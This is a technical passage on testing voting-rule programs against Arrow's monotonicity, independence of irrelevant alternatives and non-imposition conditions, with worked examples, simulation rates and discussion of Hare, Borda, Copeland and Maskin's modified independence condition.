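These facts determine the size of the smallest possible example. Let z have c first places before the change. Hare removes z first, without a tie, so x and y must have at least c + 1 each, and there are at least 3c + 2 voters. After the change Hare removes y first, so y has at most c − 1 first places. Transfers from y can therefore bring z to at most c + (c − 1) = 2c − 1 votes. To beat x, z needs more than half of all the votes, so 2(2c − 1) must exceed 3c + 2, which requires c to be at least 5. The first-place counts must then be at least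 6, 6 and 5, for a total of at least 17 voters. Violating Arrow's version of the condition requires at least as many voters as violating the winner version, since an alternative in second place can lose its lead over the third only through the same sequence of eliminations.

A run limited to ten voters would miss this failure, and a run with slightly more voters might miss it too. By the same arithmetic, tie-free examples exist for 17 voters and for every larger number except 18, 19 and 22.

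Miller shows that, in large electorates, Hare can fail in this way exactly when the alternative eliminated first, z, has more than a quarter of the first places and would beat the winner, x, one against one. The quarter comes from requiring that x can take enough votes from the runner-up, y, to push it below z without reaching a majority. In small elections these conditions may not be enough, because votes move in whole numbers. For example, first places of 4, 4 and 3 for x, y and z can meet both conditions, but two ballots must move from y to x before y falls below z, and x then wins the final count 6–5.

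### Ties in the Hare test

The 17-voter example shows why a tester who changes one ballot at a time should keep tied elections. After one of the two voters switches, x has 7 first places and y and z have 5 each. A program that removes y and z together still puts x first and fails only at the second switch. A program that breaks the tie by removing y fails at the first switch. In any such example, one switched ballot takes only one vote from y, so y cannot go from above z to below z without a tie before or after the switch. A tester who changes one ballot at a time and discards every election with a tie for last place would therefore never catch Hare failing.

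A test that changes one ballot at a time can miss violations. The Python package pref_voting includes a check of the winner version that raises a winner on one voter's ballot at a time. According to its documentation, *Monotonicity Axioms*, one-place moves are enough to find out whether a rule violates monotonicity but not to estimate how often. In the 17-voter profile, with y and z removed together when they tie, no change to a single ballot hurts x, so a count based on single ballots would find no violation in that profile.

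Ties also make smaller failures possible. If Hare removes tied alternatives together, raising x can make it lose its lead with only ten voters. Suppose x has four first places and y and z have three each. Two of y's ballots read y, z, x and the third reads y, x, z. Hare removes y and z together, and x wins. If the y, x, z voter instead puts x first, Hare removes only y, its two remaining ballots go to z, and x and z tie 5–5. A complete reversal takes 13 voters, with first places of 5, 4 and 4.

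Programs that break ties in a fixed order can violate monotonicity with fewer voters. pref_voting's *Instant Runoff TB* fails in a case with eight voters. Seven are enough if the program breaks ties by removing y before z and z before x. Suppose two voters cast x, y, z, two cast z, x, y, two cast y, z, x and one casts y, x, z. The program removes z, and x beats y 4–3. If the last voter moves x to the top, the program removes y instead, and z beats x 4–3.

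pref_voting's *Instant Runoff* records a failure with nine voters that depends on the wording of the condition. Each alternative starts with three first places, so all three win. One voter then raises one of them to the top, and it loses. This breaks the winner version if a tied winner counts as a winner. It does not break Arrow's condition, because the alternative was not above anything to begin with. A tester should record which version the script checks before comparing its results with published ones.

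### How often Hare fails

Under impartial culture, about 4.6 percent of profiles with 17 voters and three alternatives allow a monotonicity failure without ties. McCune and Graham-Squire review estimates for three-candidate elections that range from under 1 percent to nearly 7 percent, depending on the model of the voters. When all three candidates have more than a quarter of the first places, the estimates range from 10 percent to 51 percent, with the highest for a virtual three-way tie. Close elections are more prone to failure because, by Miller's first condition, a failure cannot occur when the third candidate is weak.

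Rates of monotonicity failure in real elections are mostly at the low end. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, searched the ballots of 182 American elections in which no candidate had a first-round majority. They found three, or 1.6 percent, in which some set of voters could have defeated the winner by ranking that candidate higher: the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, and the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House. McCune and Graham-Squire list a fourth, a 2022 school board election in Oakland. Keskin, Sanver and Tosunlu (2022), in *Monotonicity violations under plurality with a runoff*, examined French presidential elections, which use a runoff between two candidates, back to 1965. McCune and Graham-Squire cite an estimate that 20 percent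 of French presidential elections probably allowed a failure.

The Alaska ballots are a good test case because they combine large totals with many incomplete rankings. Mary Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Nick Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin 91,277 to 86,044. Suppose 6,000 of the voters who listed only Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would have fallen to 52,974 and been eliminated before Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola 87,888 to 85,458. A correct Hare program should reproduce both results.

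Scottish councils use the single transferable vote, the version of Hare that fills several seats. McCune and Graham-Squire analysed 1,079 Scottish elections, nearly all of them for more than one seat, and found 62 with an anomaly. In 21 of these, a winner could have lost by being ranked higher on some ballots. The others involved different paradoxes, such as a candidate who would win if there were one seat but not if there were two.

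All these counts are minimums. No one has exact conditions for a failure in elections with more than three candidates or with incomplete ballots, so the search code tries likely changes to the ballots and can miss some failures. The percentages also depend on which elections are counted. An earlier study of Californian elections and the Burlington election found one failure, which McCune and Graham-Squire report as one in 135 of all the elections, one in 37 of those that went to a second round, and one in 13 of the competitive three-candidate contests.

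### Which rules should pass

Any rule that adds up points by position passes if a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one. When x moves up one place, its own score cannot fall, the alternative it passes cannot gain, and the rest keep their scores, so x cannot lose a lead. This covers plurality and Borda. For plurality, Beckert and colleagues also describe a computer proof that holds for all inputs. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, show that five ways of scoring incomplete ballots also avoid monotonicity paradoxes. The averaging program above therefore has a bug rather than an unusual intended rule. However, Fox and Bruyns report that in 421 American elections, their Borda variants gave voters a reason to shorten their rankings or promote a compromise candidate more often than instant runoff did.

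Pairwise majority passes wherever it returns a ranking, since a rise for x can only add to its votes against the others.

Most rules that fail monotonicity remove alternatives in rounds. The encyclopedia lists plurality with a runoff, Hare, Coombs (which removes the alternative with the most last places) and Nanson (which removes those with below-average Borda scores). It also lists Dodgson's method, which has no rounds and elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots to beat every other candidate head to head.

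For less familiar rules, a tester can compare results with those of a search by pref_voting. The search covered all essentially different profiles with three candidates and up to 17 voters, and smaller numbers of voters for four and five candidates. It found no violation of the winner version for Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise wins and losses, or for Ranked Pairs and several other rules based on pairwise comparisons. Raynaud, which eliminates candidates by their pairwise defeats, failed with three candidates and five voters. Stable Voting, a newer rule based on pairwise margins, passed on every profile with three candidates but failed with four candidates and four voters, so a program for such a rule would pass the entire test on three alternatives even though the rule is not monotonic.

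## Independence of irrelevant alternatives: does the order of two alternatives depend on a third?

The monotonicity test moves x up on some ballots and checks that this does not hurt x. Arrow's third condition concerns ballot changes that keep each voter's order of x and y the same. If each voter ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the social ranking of x and y must be the same in both, even if voters rank a third alternative, z, differently.

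Arrow pointed out that the social choices between pairs determine the whole social ranking, so a test of every pair also covers larger sets.

Borda breaks the condition with five voters. Three of them vote x, y, z in both elections. The other two change their ballots from y, z, x to y, x, z:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| 2 voters | y, z, x | y, x, z |
| Points for x | 6 | 8 |
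| Points for y | 7 | 7 |
| Points for z | 2 | 0 |
| Social ranking | y, x, z | x, y, z |

Nobody changed their mind about x and y. Two voters lowered z from second place to third, and x overtook y as a result.

Under the Borda count, the order of two alternatives *x* and *y* can depend on a third, *z*, because points depend on how far apart a voter ranks them. A ballot with *x* above *y* gives *x* one more point than *y* if the two are adjacent, and two more if *z* is between them. If *a* voters prefer *x* to *y* and *b* voters prefer *y* to *x*, then *x*'s lead over *y* can be anything from *a* − 2*b* to 2*a* − *b*, depending on where the voters put *z*. The voters' preferences between *x* and *y* therefore determine the Borda order of the two only when one side is more than twice as large as the other.

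### Comparing every profile

To test independence for x and y with three voters and three alternatives, the tester sorts the 216 strict profiles by which voters prefer x to y. There are eight such patterns. Each voter has three ballots with x above y and three with y above x, so each pattern covers 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles. The program must give the same social order of x and y for all 27 profiles in a pattern. Sorting this way avoids comparing the 23,220 pairs of profiles one at a time.

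Repeating this for the other two pairs gives 24 groups of 27 profiles. Each profile belongs to three groups, one for each pair, so the 216 stored results from the earlier tests are enough. For each group, the tester lists which results occur: x above y, y above x, or a tie. If more than one result occurs in a group, any two of its profiles with different results form a counterexample.

Borda fails in 18 of the 24 groups and passes in the six where the voters are unanimous about the pair. In each of the other 18, the vote on the pair is two to one, and the majority's choice leads in 23 profiles, ties in four and never falls behind. A script that checked only for reversals would therefore pass a Borda program on all 216 profiles, so the script has to count a change from a lead to a tie as a failure.

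Once the test has found a bad group, it can narrow the failure down to a change in one ballot. The three ballots with x above y are x, y, z; x, z, y; and z, x, y. A voter can get from each to the next by moving z one place. Any two profiles in a group are therefore linked by a chain of such moves, and if the social order of x and y differs between the two profiles, it must change at some step. In the five-voter example, x and y tie at 7 points after the first of the two voters has moved z, and x leads after the second.

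The tester needs to check every pair, because the condition allows a program to treat pairs differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase, a social welfare function may "shift gears" between one pair and the next. If the pairwise majority program with an insertion sort, described under admissibility, reads the alternatives in the order x, y, z, it always orders x and y as the majority does, so a tester who tried only that pair would find nothing wrong. But when the majorities form a cycle, the program prints x above z or y above z against a two-to-one vote. Six of the 24 groups fail, and all six involve z. The independence test detects the hidden cycle that the ranking check missed.

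If ballots allow ties, each voter can prefer x, prefer y or tie them, so each pair has 27 patterns, and the 2,197 profiles fall into 81 groups of unequal size across all the pairs. A script that saves space by recording only whether each voter ranks x at least as high as y tests a stricter condition, which the encyclopedia warns is easy to mistake for Arrow's. Suppose voter 1 prefers y to x in both of two profiles, while voter 2 ties them in the first and prefers x in the second. The script records "no, yes" both times. Pairwise majority puts y above x in the first profile and ties them in the second. Arrow's condition allows this change because voter 2's opinion of the pair has changed, but the script would report a breach.

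### Redrawing the ballots

With c alternatives and v voters, each group contains (c!/2)^v strict profiles. That is 1,728 for four alternatives and three voters, and 59,049 for three alternatives and ten voters. A full test of the second case takes more than 60 million runs. For larger elections, the tester has to sample profiles.

Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Finding the Fairest Voting System Using Likelihood Analysis*, start from one random profile. For each pair of alternatives, they note the social order and count how many voters prefer each alternative to the other. They then draw 500 new profiles with the same two counts. If any of them gives a different social order of the pair, the original profile counts as a violation. With three alternatives, testing one profile takes up to 1,500 further elections.

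The redraw preserves the number of voters on each side of the pair, whereas the condition fixes each voter's own order of x and y. The difference doesn't matter for rules that ignore who cast which ballot, but it does for a program that copies voter 1's ballot. Such a program satisfies independence, but the redraw could reverse voter 1's order of x and y, and the test would then wrongly report a violation. A tester who does not yet know how the program treats voters should redraw each ballot separately and keep that voter's order of the pair.

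The method can also miss violations, as Pandit and Cutrone acknowledge, and more easily when there are many voters. Suppose 20 of 30 voters prefer x to y. Borda puts x ahead unless all 20 rank z above or below both x and y and the other ten all rank z between them, in which case x and y tie. If the redraw picks at random, for each voter, one of the three ballots that keep x and y in order, the tie occurs about once in 200 million draws. If the redraw instead makes every tally of the ballots equally likely, the tie occurs once in 726 draws on average, and 500 draws have about a 50% chance of including it. The tester can also build the two extreme profiles directly. One has z between x and y on every ballot that favours x and on none that favours y, and the other has the reverse. For Borda with three alternatives, these two profiles are enough to show whether z can change the order of x and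 y, however many voters there are.

### Why two studies disagree

Dougherty and Heckelman (2020), in *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions*, estimated how often voting rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pandit and Cutrone later found higher violation rates for the Dowdall, Coombs, Copeland and Baldwin rules. The difference was around 20 percentage points for Coombs and Copeland in the model that makes every tally equally likely.

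Copeland's rule gives an alternative one point for each opponent it beats head to head and half a point for each tie. Dougherty and Heckelman concluded that the rule cannot violate independence when a majority of voters have identical preferences. In Pandit and Cutrone's counterexample, two voters rank the alternatives x, y, z and one ranks them y, z, x. Copeland's rule puts x first with two points, y second with one and z last with none. One of the first two voters then switches to z, x, y. All three voters still rank x and y in the same order as before, but the ballots now form a cycle, so each alternative has one point and x ties with y.

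The mistaken conclusion would account for a gap of about the size that Pandit and Cutrone report. When there are many voters and every tally is equally likely, one ballot has more than half the votes in 18.75 percent of elections. A method that passed Copeland on all of these would undercount by nearly that much. Under impartial culture, each of the six ballots gets about a sixth of the votes in a large electorate, so one ballot hardly ever has a majority. This fits Pandit and Cutrone's remark that the two studies differ mainly in the model where every tally is equally likely.

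The studies also disagree about even and odd electorates. Dougherty and Heckelman reported that Copeland violates independence more often with an even number of voters than with the odd numbers on either side, because ties are more common. Pandit and Cutrone found the opposite for three alternatives, with a violation rate of 97.35 percent for three voters and 73.63 percent for four. Exact counting supports Pandit and Cutrone in this case. Four voters with strict ballots cannot produce a cycle, so a three-to-one majority for x over y always keeps x ahead, and only a pair that splits two to two can violate independence. With five voters, a cycle is possible even when x beats y four to one, and all but 6 of the 7,776 profiles violate independence.

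Plurality raises a similar problem. The file *devVoteR_Keiths_arrow2_anes.R* is a development copy of a program headed with the title of Dougherty and Heckelman's paper. In a comment, the programmer was "pretty sure" that plurality violates the condition for every profile, but warned that the procedure might not detect this. The programmer was right about plurality. Whatever the votes on x and y, if everyone puts z first, x and y tie with no first places. If those who prefer x to y put x first and the rest put z first, x beats y. If nobody prefers x to y, the same argument works with x and y exchanged. The order of x and y therefore varies within every group of profiles that have the same votes on the two. The same two elections show that Hare also violates the condition when it removes tied alternatives together.

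### How often each rule fails

These are Pandit and Cutrone's simulated rates under impartial culture, in percent:

| Rule | 3 alternatives, 3 voters | 3 alternatives, 4 voters | 3 alternatives, 10 voters | 4 alternatives, 3 voters | 4 alternatives, 4 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, Coombs, Baldwin | 97.35 | 73.63 | 94.79 | 99.78 | 99.96 |
| Copeland | 97.35 | 73.63 | 99.99 | 99.78 | 99.96 |
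| Dowdall | 97.35 | 99.52 | 99.79 | 99.78 | 99.96 |
| Ranked Pairs | 58.43 | 73.63 | 92.88 | 92.39 | 93.71 |

Baldwin removes the alternative with the lowest Borda score in each round, and Dowdall awards 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Plurality and Hare should be at 100 percent in every column, by the argument above. Pairwise majority should be at zero because it uses only the votes on the pair.

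A rate of 97 percent means that, for 97 percent of profiles, some other profile has the same votes on some pair of alternatives but produces a different social order for that pair. An election can count toward this rate even if nothing went wrong in it.

The first Borda figure is easy to check by hand. With three voters, Borda passes only when all three ballots are identical. This is true of six of the 216 profiles, so Borda fails on the other 210, or 97.2 percent, against 97.35 in the simulation. With four voters, a three-to-one majority exceeds the two-to-one limit, so Borda fails only when some pair splits evenly, which happens in 954 of 1,296 profiles, or 73.6 percent. If every tally is equally likely, Borda fails on 50 of the 56 three-voter tallies, or 89.3 percent, against 89.08 in Pandit and Cutrone's simulation.

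Dowdall does worse than Borda with four voters because second place is worth only slightly more than third place. Three voters who rank z, x, y give x half a point more than y in total. A fourth who ranks y, z, x gives y two thirds of a point more than x, so y finishes above x even though three of the four voters prefer x.

The low figure for Ranked Pairs with three voters comes from how ties are handled. Pandit and Cutrone say that they take equally large victories in random order, but then almost every profile with a divided pair would fail, and the rate would be close to Borda's. If the program instead accepts equal victories in alphabetical order of the winner, it gives the same rankings as the insertion-sort program above, and 126 of the 216 profiles fail, or 58.3 percent. The published figure of 58.43 percent suggests that the simulation used a fixed order. Two correct programs for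 Ranked Pairs can thus differ by almost 40 percentage points on this test because they break ties differently.

These rates differ less between rules as the electorate grows, so they can help identify a rule mostly in small elections. Under impartial culture with three alternatives, every rule in the table reaches at least 99 percent by 30 voters. In the other model, with 10,000 voters, Borda is at 84.12 percent and Ranked Pairs at 75.87 percent.

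### Deleting an alternative

Arrow introduced the condition with a story about a candidate who dies after the voters have filed their rankings. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling. His example has four candidates, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for first through fourth place. Two voters rank x, y, z, w and a third ranks z, w, x, y. The totals are x 10, z 8, y 7 and w 5, so x wins. Removing y and recounting with weights of 3, 2 and 1 leaves x and z tied at 7.

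This example does not test Condition 3, which compares two profiles over the same alternatives, before and after voters change their rankings. In the example, the voters' preferences stay the same and the list of candidates shrinks. Arrow pictured a community that has already ranked everyone and can pass over the dead candidate's name. If a tester strikes y from that ranking, x still leads. The tie appears only when the tester strikes y from the ballots and recounts.

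According to the encyclopedia, Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with a different one, and Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman argued in 1991 that he had not. Paramesh Ray distinguished several notions of independence, also in 1973. In *Elections and Strategic Voting* (2019), Dasgupta and Maskin state the deletion version for winners, which requires a winning candidate to still win after some losing candidates drop out. They credit it to John Nash and note that his condition and Arrow's have the same name but are not equivalent.

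Arrow's example becomes a proper test of Condition 3 if the tester moves y to the bottom of every ballot instead of deleting it. The ballots are then x, z, w, y twice and z, w, x, y once, and x and z now tie at 10 points. No voter has changed the order of x and z, so Borda fails. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) uses the same device, treating a candidate who does not run as one whom all voters rank last. For plurality, Borda, Hare and pairwise majority, a candidate at the bottom of every ballot does not affect the order of the others.

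The deletion test and the test that moves an alternative to the bottom can give different results for the same program. Suppose a bug makes the program copy voter 1's ballot when the number of alternatives is odd and voter 2's when it is even. The program satisfies independence for any fixed number of alternatives, but deleting one can reverse the whole result. A failure after a deletion therefore does not by itself refute independence, whereas a failure after moving an alternative to the bottom does. If the order of x and y stays the same through every deletion until only x and y remain, it must match the result of a two-way election, which depends only on the votes on x and y. Passing every deletion therefore proves independence.

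Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, treat the two conditions as equivalent and use deletion to measure how badly a rule fails on a given profile. They delete each candidate in turn, rerun the rule, and count the swaps of neighbours needed to turn the old ranking, without that candidate, into the new one. They divide the total number of swaps by the largest possible total, m(m − 1)(m − 2)/2 for m candidates, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that no deletion changed the order of the remaining candidates.

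In the first election of the five-voter example, Borda ranks the candidates y, x, z. If z is deleted, x beats y 3–2, so the two trade places, which counts as one swap. Deleting x or y doesn't change the order of the other two. Three candidates allow at most 3 swaps in total, so Borda scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Plurality ranks the candidates x, y, z, and no deletion changes that order, so it scores 1 here, though it fails Condition 3 in every simulation.

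One profile is weak evidence about the rules in general, and the rules rank differently on real ballots. Sana and colleagues scored 1,070 Scottish local elections and a set of simulated ones under plurality, Borda, the single transferable vote, and two rules that give a point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates. Borda consistently scored highest. Yet Pandit and Cutrone found that, under impartial culture, Borda fails on nearly every profile once there are a few dozen voters. These failures are usually mild, but a pass-or-fail test does not measure their severity.

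### Whether a rule should have to pass

Theorists dispute this condition more often than any of Arrow's others. Anyone who treats a failed test as a defect in the voting rule, and not just a fact about it, takes a side in that dispute.

In 1963 Arrow also defended the condition on the grounds that welfare judgments should rest on what people can observe, and that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable alternatives. Hansson objected that this argument concerns one given set of available alternatives, while the condition applies to every set. The encyclopedia reports that Gerry Mackie finds the word "irrelevant" misleading. In the 2000 American presidential election, the ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush plainly should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But the condition also forbids it to depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot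 and whose support was as observable as anyone's.

In 1952, Ian Little objected to comparing profiles at all. He argued that if people's tastes change, we have a new world and a new social order, and the new order need not resemble the old one in any particular way. His argument applies to judgments about a society's welfare, where only one set of preferences is real. It has less force against a voting rule, which people adopt in advance and apply to whatever ballots voters cast.

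Iain McLean defends the condition as a guard against strategic voting: "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability". Reversing the five-voter example shows what he means. Suppose the two voters sincerely rank y, x, z. Borda elects x by 8 to 7. If they pretend to prefer z to x, y wins by 7 to 6.

The other argument concerns spoilers, candidates who cannot win but change who wins. Maskin imagines a Republican primary in which 40 percent rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality elects Trump, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If the Rubio voters move Rubio to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich wins with 60 percent. No voter has changed the order of Trump and Kasich, so independence requires both elections to rank the two the same way, and plurality violates it.

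### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin accepts the argument from spoilers but thinks the condition is stronger than that argument requires. In his next example, 45 percent of voters rank x, z, y and 55 percent rank y, x, z. With 100 voters and 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, Borda gives x 245, y 210 and z 145. If the first group moves z to the bottom, x still has 245 but y rises to 255 and overtakes x. This breaks independence, but Maskin argues that the change makes sense because a voter who places z between x and y probably feels more strongly about x over y than one who ranks them next to each other.

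He argues for "probably" as follows. An observer who knows nothing about the alternatives must treat each voter's levels of liking as equally likely to belong to any of them. If a voter has three levels, high, middle and low, the gap between x and y is the full distance from high to low when z lies between them, and only part of that distance otherwise. The expected gap is therefore larger when z lies between x and y. The observer can draw no other inference of this type, so cannot tell whether the gap is larger with z above both or below both.

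Maskin proposes *modified independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The social order of x and y must be the same in two profiles if each voter ranks x and y the same way in both, with the same number of alternatives between them.

The exhaustive test needs only a finer sorting of the profiles. With three alternatives, a voter can rank x above y or y above x, in either case with or without z between them. Three voters have 64 such patterns for each pair, so each pair sorts the 216 profiles into 64 groups of one to eight profiles, which makes 192 groups across the three pairs. Borda passes because the difference in points between x and y on each ballot depends only on their order and the number of alternatives between them. A correct Borda program should therefore show the same points margin between x and y in every profile of a group.

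Plurality voting fails this condition. Two voters who rank x, y, z and one who ranks y, x, z put x ahead of y by two first places to one. If the first two voters switch to z, x, y, then y has one first place and x has none, so y goes above x. No voter has changed the order of x and y, and no voter places z between them in either election. Maskin shows that runoff voting and instant runoff fail too. In his example of a primary, suppose the Rubio group has 35 percent of the voters and the Kasich group has 25. Kasich is eliminated first and Trump wins, but if the Rubio voters move Rubio from the top of their ballots to the bottom, Kasich wins immediately with 60 percent.

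The modified condition removes spoilers only in Maskin's sense, in which some voters move a candidate from the bottom of the ballot to the top. In his 45–55 example, every voter ranks z directly below x, as they might if z were a slightly worse copy of x. Dasgupta and Maskin use the same ballots to show that Borda violates the deletion condition, since x wins with z in the race and y wins without z. The supporters of x could therefore elect x by nominating z. The position of z would then not show how strongly anyone feels, because the alternatives would no longer be interchangeable to an observer. Maskin justifies the assumption that they are interchangeable by supposing that society picks its rule before it knows which alternatives will arise.

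His main result is that only the Borda count satisfies both the modified condition and a handful of others that almost every familiar rule satisfies. The others are unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of alternatives, continuity, positive responsiveness, and ranking consistency. *Positive responsiveness* requires that if x rises relative to y on some ballot, x does not fall relative to y in the social ranking, and a tie between them breaks in x's favour. *Ranking consistency* requires that if several separate groups of voters all produce the same strict social ranking, its top alternative also comes top when the groups vote together.

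Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and later papers examine what holds without that assumption. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finitely many voters by adding an axiom that limits how much the social ranking can change when voters' preferences change slightly. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the modified condition and other sensible requirements yet are far from Borda, and identifies cases in which Borda is the only possible rule. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) gives a version of Maskin's theorem for more than three candidates and finitely many voters, in which Borda is the only rule left once unanimity is added. A program that passes the modified test on three alternatives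 may therefore implement some other rule, so the tester should repeat the test with four.

Whether this argument ends with Borda depends on how one weakens the condition. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken it differently, to a condition they call Coherent IIA. Together with five axioms that many known voting procedures satisfy, Coherent IIA singles out Split Cycle, their own method for deciding when one candidate defeats another.

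## Non-imposition: can every alternative come out ahead?

Under the independence condition, only the voters' orders of x and y may affect the social order of those two. A program can satisfy the condition by ignoring even those orders. Non-imposition, the fourth condition, rules this out.

Arrow calls a social welfare function *imposed* if, for some pair of alternatives x and y, y can never finish above x, even if every voter prefers y. He calls such preferences "taboo" and had in mind societies that decide by custom or religious code. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a theocracy that lets only candidates of the state religion win. This counts as imposition only if the other candidates are on the ballot. If the authorities keep them off it, they are not alternatives, and the rule may treat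 the remaining candidates evenly.

A single fixed pair violates the condition, but sometimes a rule fixes a pair on purpose. For example, an election office may want withdrawn candidates at the bottom of the printed result. Arrow noted that his condition is stronger than his proof requires, because the proof still works with some fixed pairs as long as at least three alternatives have no fixed pairs among them. A useful test report therefore lists the fixed pairs so that someone can compare them with the specification.

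Passing this test is weak evidence of fairness. Suppose a program puts x above y unless all three voters prefer y. Then y finishes ahead in only 27 of the 216 strict profiles, but one such profile is enough to show that the program does not impose x over y.

### Looking for witnesses

The tester needs one witness for each ordered pair of alternatives, which makes six for three alternatives, 12 for four and 90 for ten.

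To find a profile that ranks x above y, the tester should first have every voter put x at the top. If that doesn't put x ahead, less support is unlikely to. Borda returns x, y, z when everyone votes x, y, z, and the reverse when everyone votes z, y, x, so these two elections cover all six ordered pairs. No program can prove non-imposition in one election, because a single ranking cannot put x above y and y above x. Plurality leaves y and z tied when everyone votes x, y, z, so it needs three unanimous elections, one for each alternative.

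If a unanimous election does not put an alternative ahead, the tester should search other profiles for one that does. For three voters and three alternatives, the 216 results stored from the earlier tests are enough to determine whether such a profile exists.

Arrow's non-imposition condition requires that x finish strictly above y in some profile, so a tie between them is not enough. Tanaka (2003), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*, calls this requirement "strict non-imposition" and uses "non-imposition" for a weaker one that a tie satisfies. A program that always declares a tie between all alternatives passes the weaker test on every pair, so the tester should check whether the script compares scores with "greater than" or "greater than or equal to".

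### Three versions of the condition

Software authors use the name "non-imposition" for at least three requirements:

- **Pair version.** Each alternative finishes above each other one in some profile. This is Arrow's condition.
- **Ranking version.** Every strict ranking of the alternatives is the result for some profile.
- **Winner version.** Each alternative is the sole winner in some profile. Endriss and Schmidtlein use this for functions that return winners.

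The confusion arises because one definition can produce either version, depending on what the program returns. Beckert and colleagues define non-imposition as the requirement that each possible election result has a profile leading to it. If the program announces a winner, this is the winner version, plus the requirement that a tie must also occur if the program can report one. If the program returns a ranking, it is the ranking version.

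Suppose a program finds the plurality winner correctly but then lists the others in the order of the candidate file, starting after the winner and wrapping around at the end. If the file lists x, y, z, the program can return only x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Each alternative wins in one of these rankings, and each pair appears in both orders. For example, x is above z in the first ranking and below it in the other two. So the program passes the pair and winner versions but fails the ranking version, because it never returns x, z, y.

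Another program compares only x and y and always prints z between them. It can print only two rankings, xzy and yzx. Each is the reverse of the other, so either alternative in any pair can rank above the other, but z never wins.

| Program | Pair version | Ranking version | Winner version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, three voters | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plurality, two voters | Pass | Fail | Pass |
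| Winner first, then the candidate file in order | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| z always between x and y | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A program that returns rankings and passes the ranking version also passes the winner version. It then passes the pair version too, because a sole winner finishes above every other alternative. The ranking version is too strict for a general test. With two voters and three alternatives, plurality always produces a tie, because at most two alternatives can receive first-place votes, so a correct program fails. If the script also requires every ranking with ties, plurality fails with three voters too. It can return only 10 of the 13 rankings, because three first-place votes cannot leave two alternatives tied for the lead with the third behind them.

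### A loop that stops early

Suppose a plurality program counts first places one candidate at a time, and a bug makes the loop stop one candidate early. The last candidate, z, then always has a total of zero, so it can tie with another candidate that has no first places, but it can never rank above any candidate.

The tester finds a witness profile for each of x above y, y above x, x above z and y above z, but none for z above x or z above y. When all three voters put z first, every total is zero and the program returns a three-way tie. A correct plurality program puts z above x in 80 of the 216 strict profiles.

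The fault gives a wrong ranking whenever somebody puts z first, which happens in 152 of the 216 profiles. Yet the other four tests have the same results as for a correct plurality program. The output is always a ranking, raising an alternative never hurts it, and no voter is a dictator. The program violates independence, but so does plurality. The non-imposition test would also miss the fault if it counted a tie as a witness or required only that z be among the winners, because the three-way tie would then be enough for a pass.

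The effect of such a mistake depends on which loop contains it. In the plurality program that Beckert and colleagues verify, one loop counts the ballots and another finds the winner. If the winner loop stopped one candidate early, z could never win, and the program would fail the winner version. If the counting loop stopped one ballot early, the program would ignore the last voter. With three voters, the other two could still put any alternative ahead of any other, so the program would pass every version that a correct plurality program for two voters passes.

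### From three conditions to unanimity

Arrow wanted all choices to be possible "if unanimously desired by the group". Non-imposition alone does not guarantee that the program follows a unanimous vote, since it requires only that some profile lead the program to rank x above y, and voters in that profile may not even prefer x. Arrow proved in three steps that non-imposition, monotonicity and independence together guarantee *unanimity*: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the social ranking.

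1. By non-imposition, there is a profile, A, whose social ranking puts x above y.
2. Move x to the top of every ballot in A and leave the order of the other alternatives unchanged. Call the result B. By monotonicity, x is still above y.
3. Take any profile C in which every voter prefers x to y. Every voter also prefers x to y in B, so B and C contain the same votes on x and y. By independence, the social order of x and y is the same in both, and x is above y in C.

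In this example, x starts with the support of only one voter against y:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Why x is above y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x, y, z | z, y, x | y, z, x | Assumed witness |
| B | x, y, z | x, z, y | x, y, z | Monotonicity |
| C | z, x, y | z, x, y | x, z, y | Independence |

The proof never uses transitivity, so it also applies to a pairwise majority program that returns a table of comparisons, even though that table can contain a cycle. But the program must accept profile B. If it permits only ballots that are single-peaked along x, y, z, the second step can fail, because moving x to the top of z, y, x gives x, z, y, which is not a permitted ballot. Julian Blau's 1957 theorem, as Eichinger presents it, includes the necessary assumption that every profile is permitted. Under that assumption, unanimity and non-imposition are equivalent for any rule that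 satisfies monotonicity and independence. Unanimity implies non-imposition because x comes out ahead of y whenever every ballot puts x above y.

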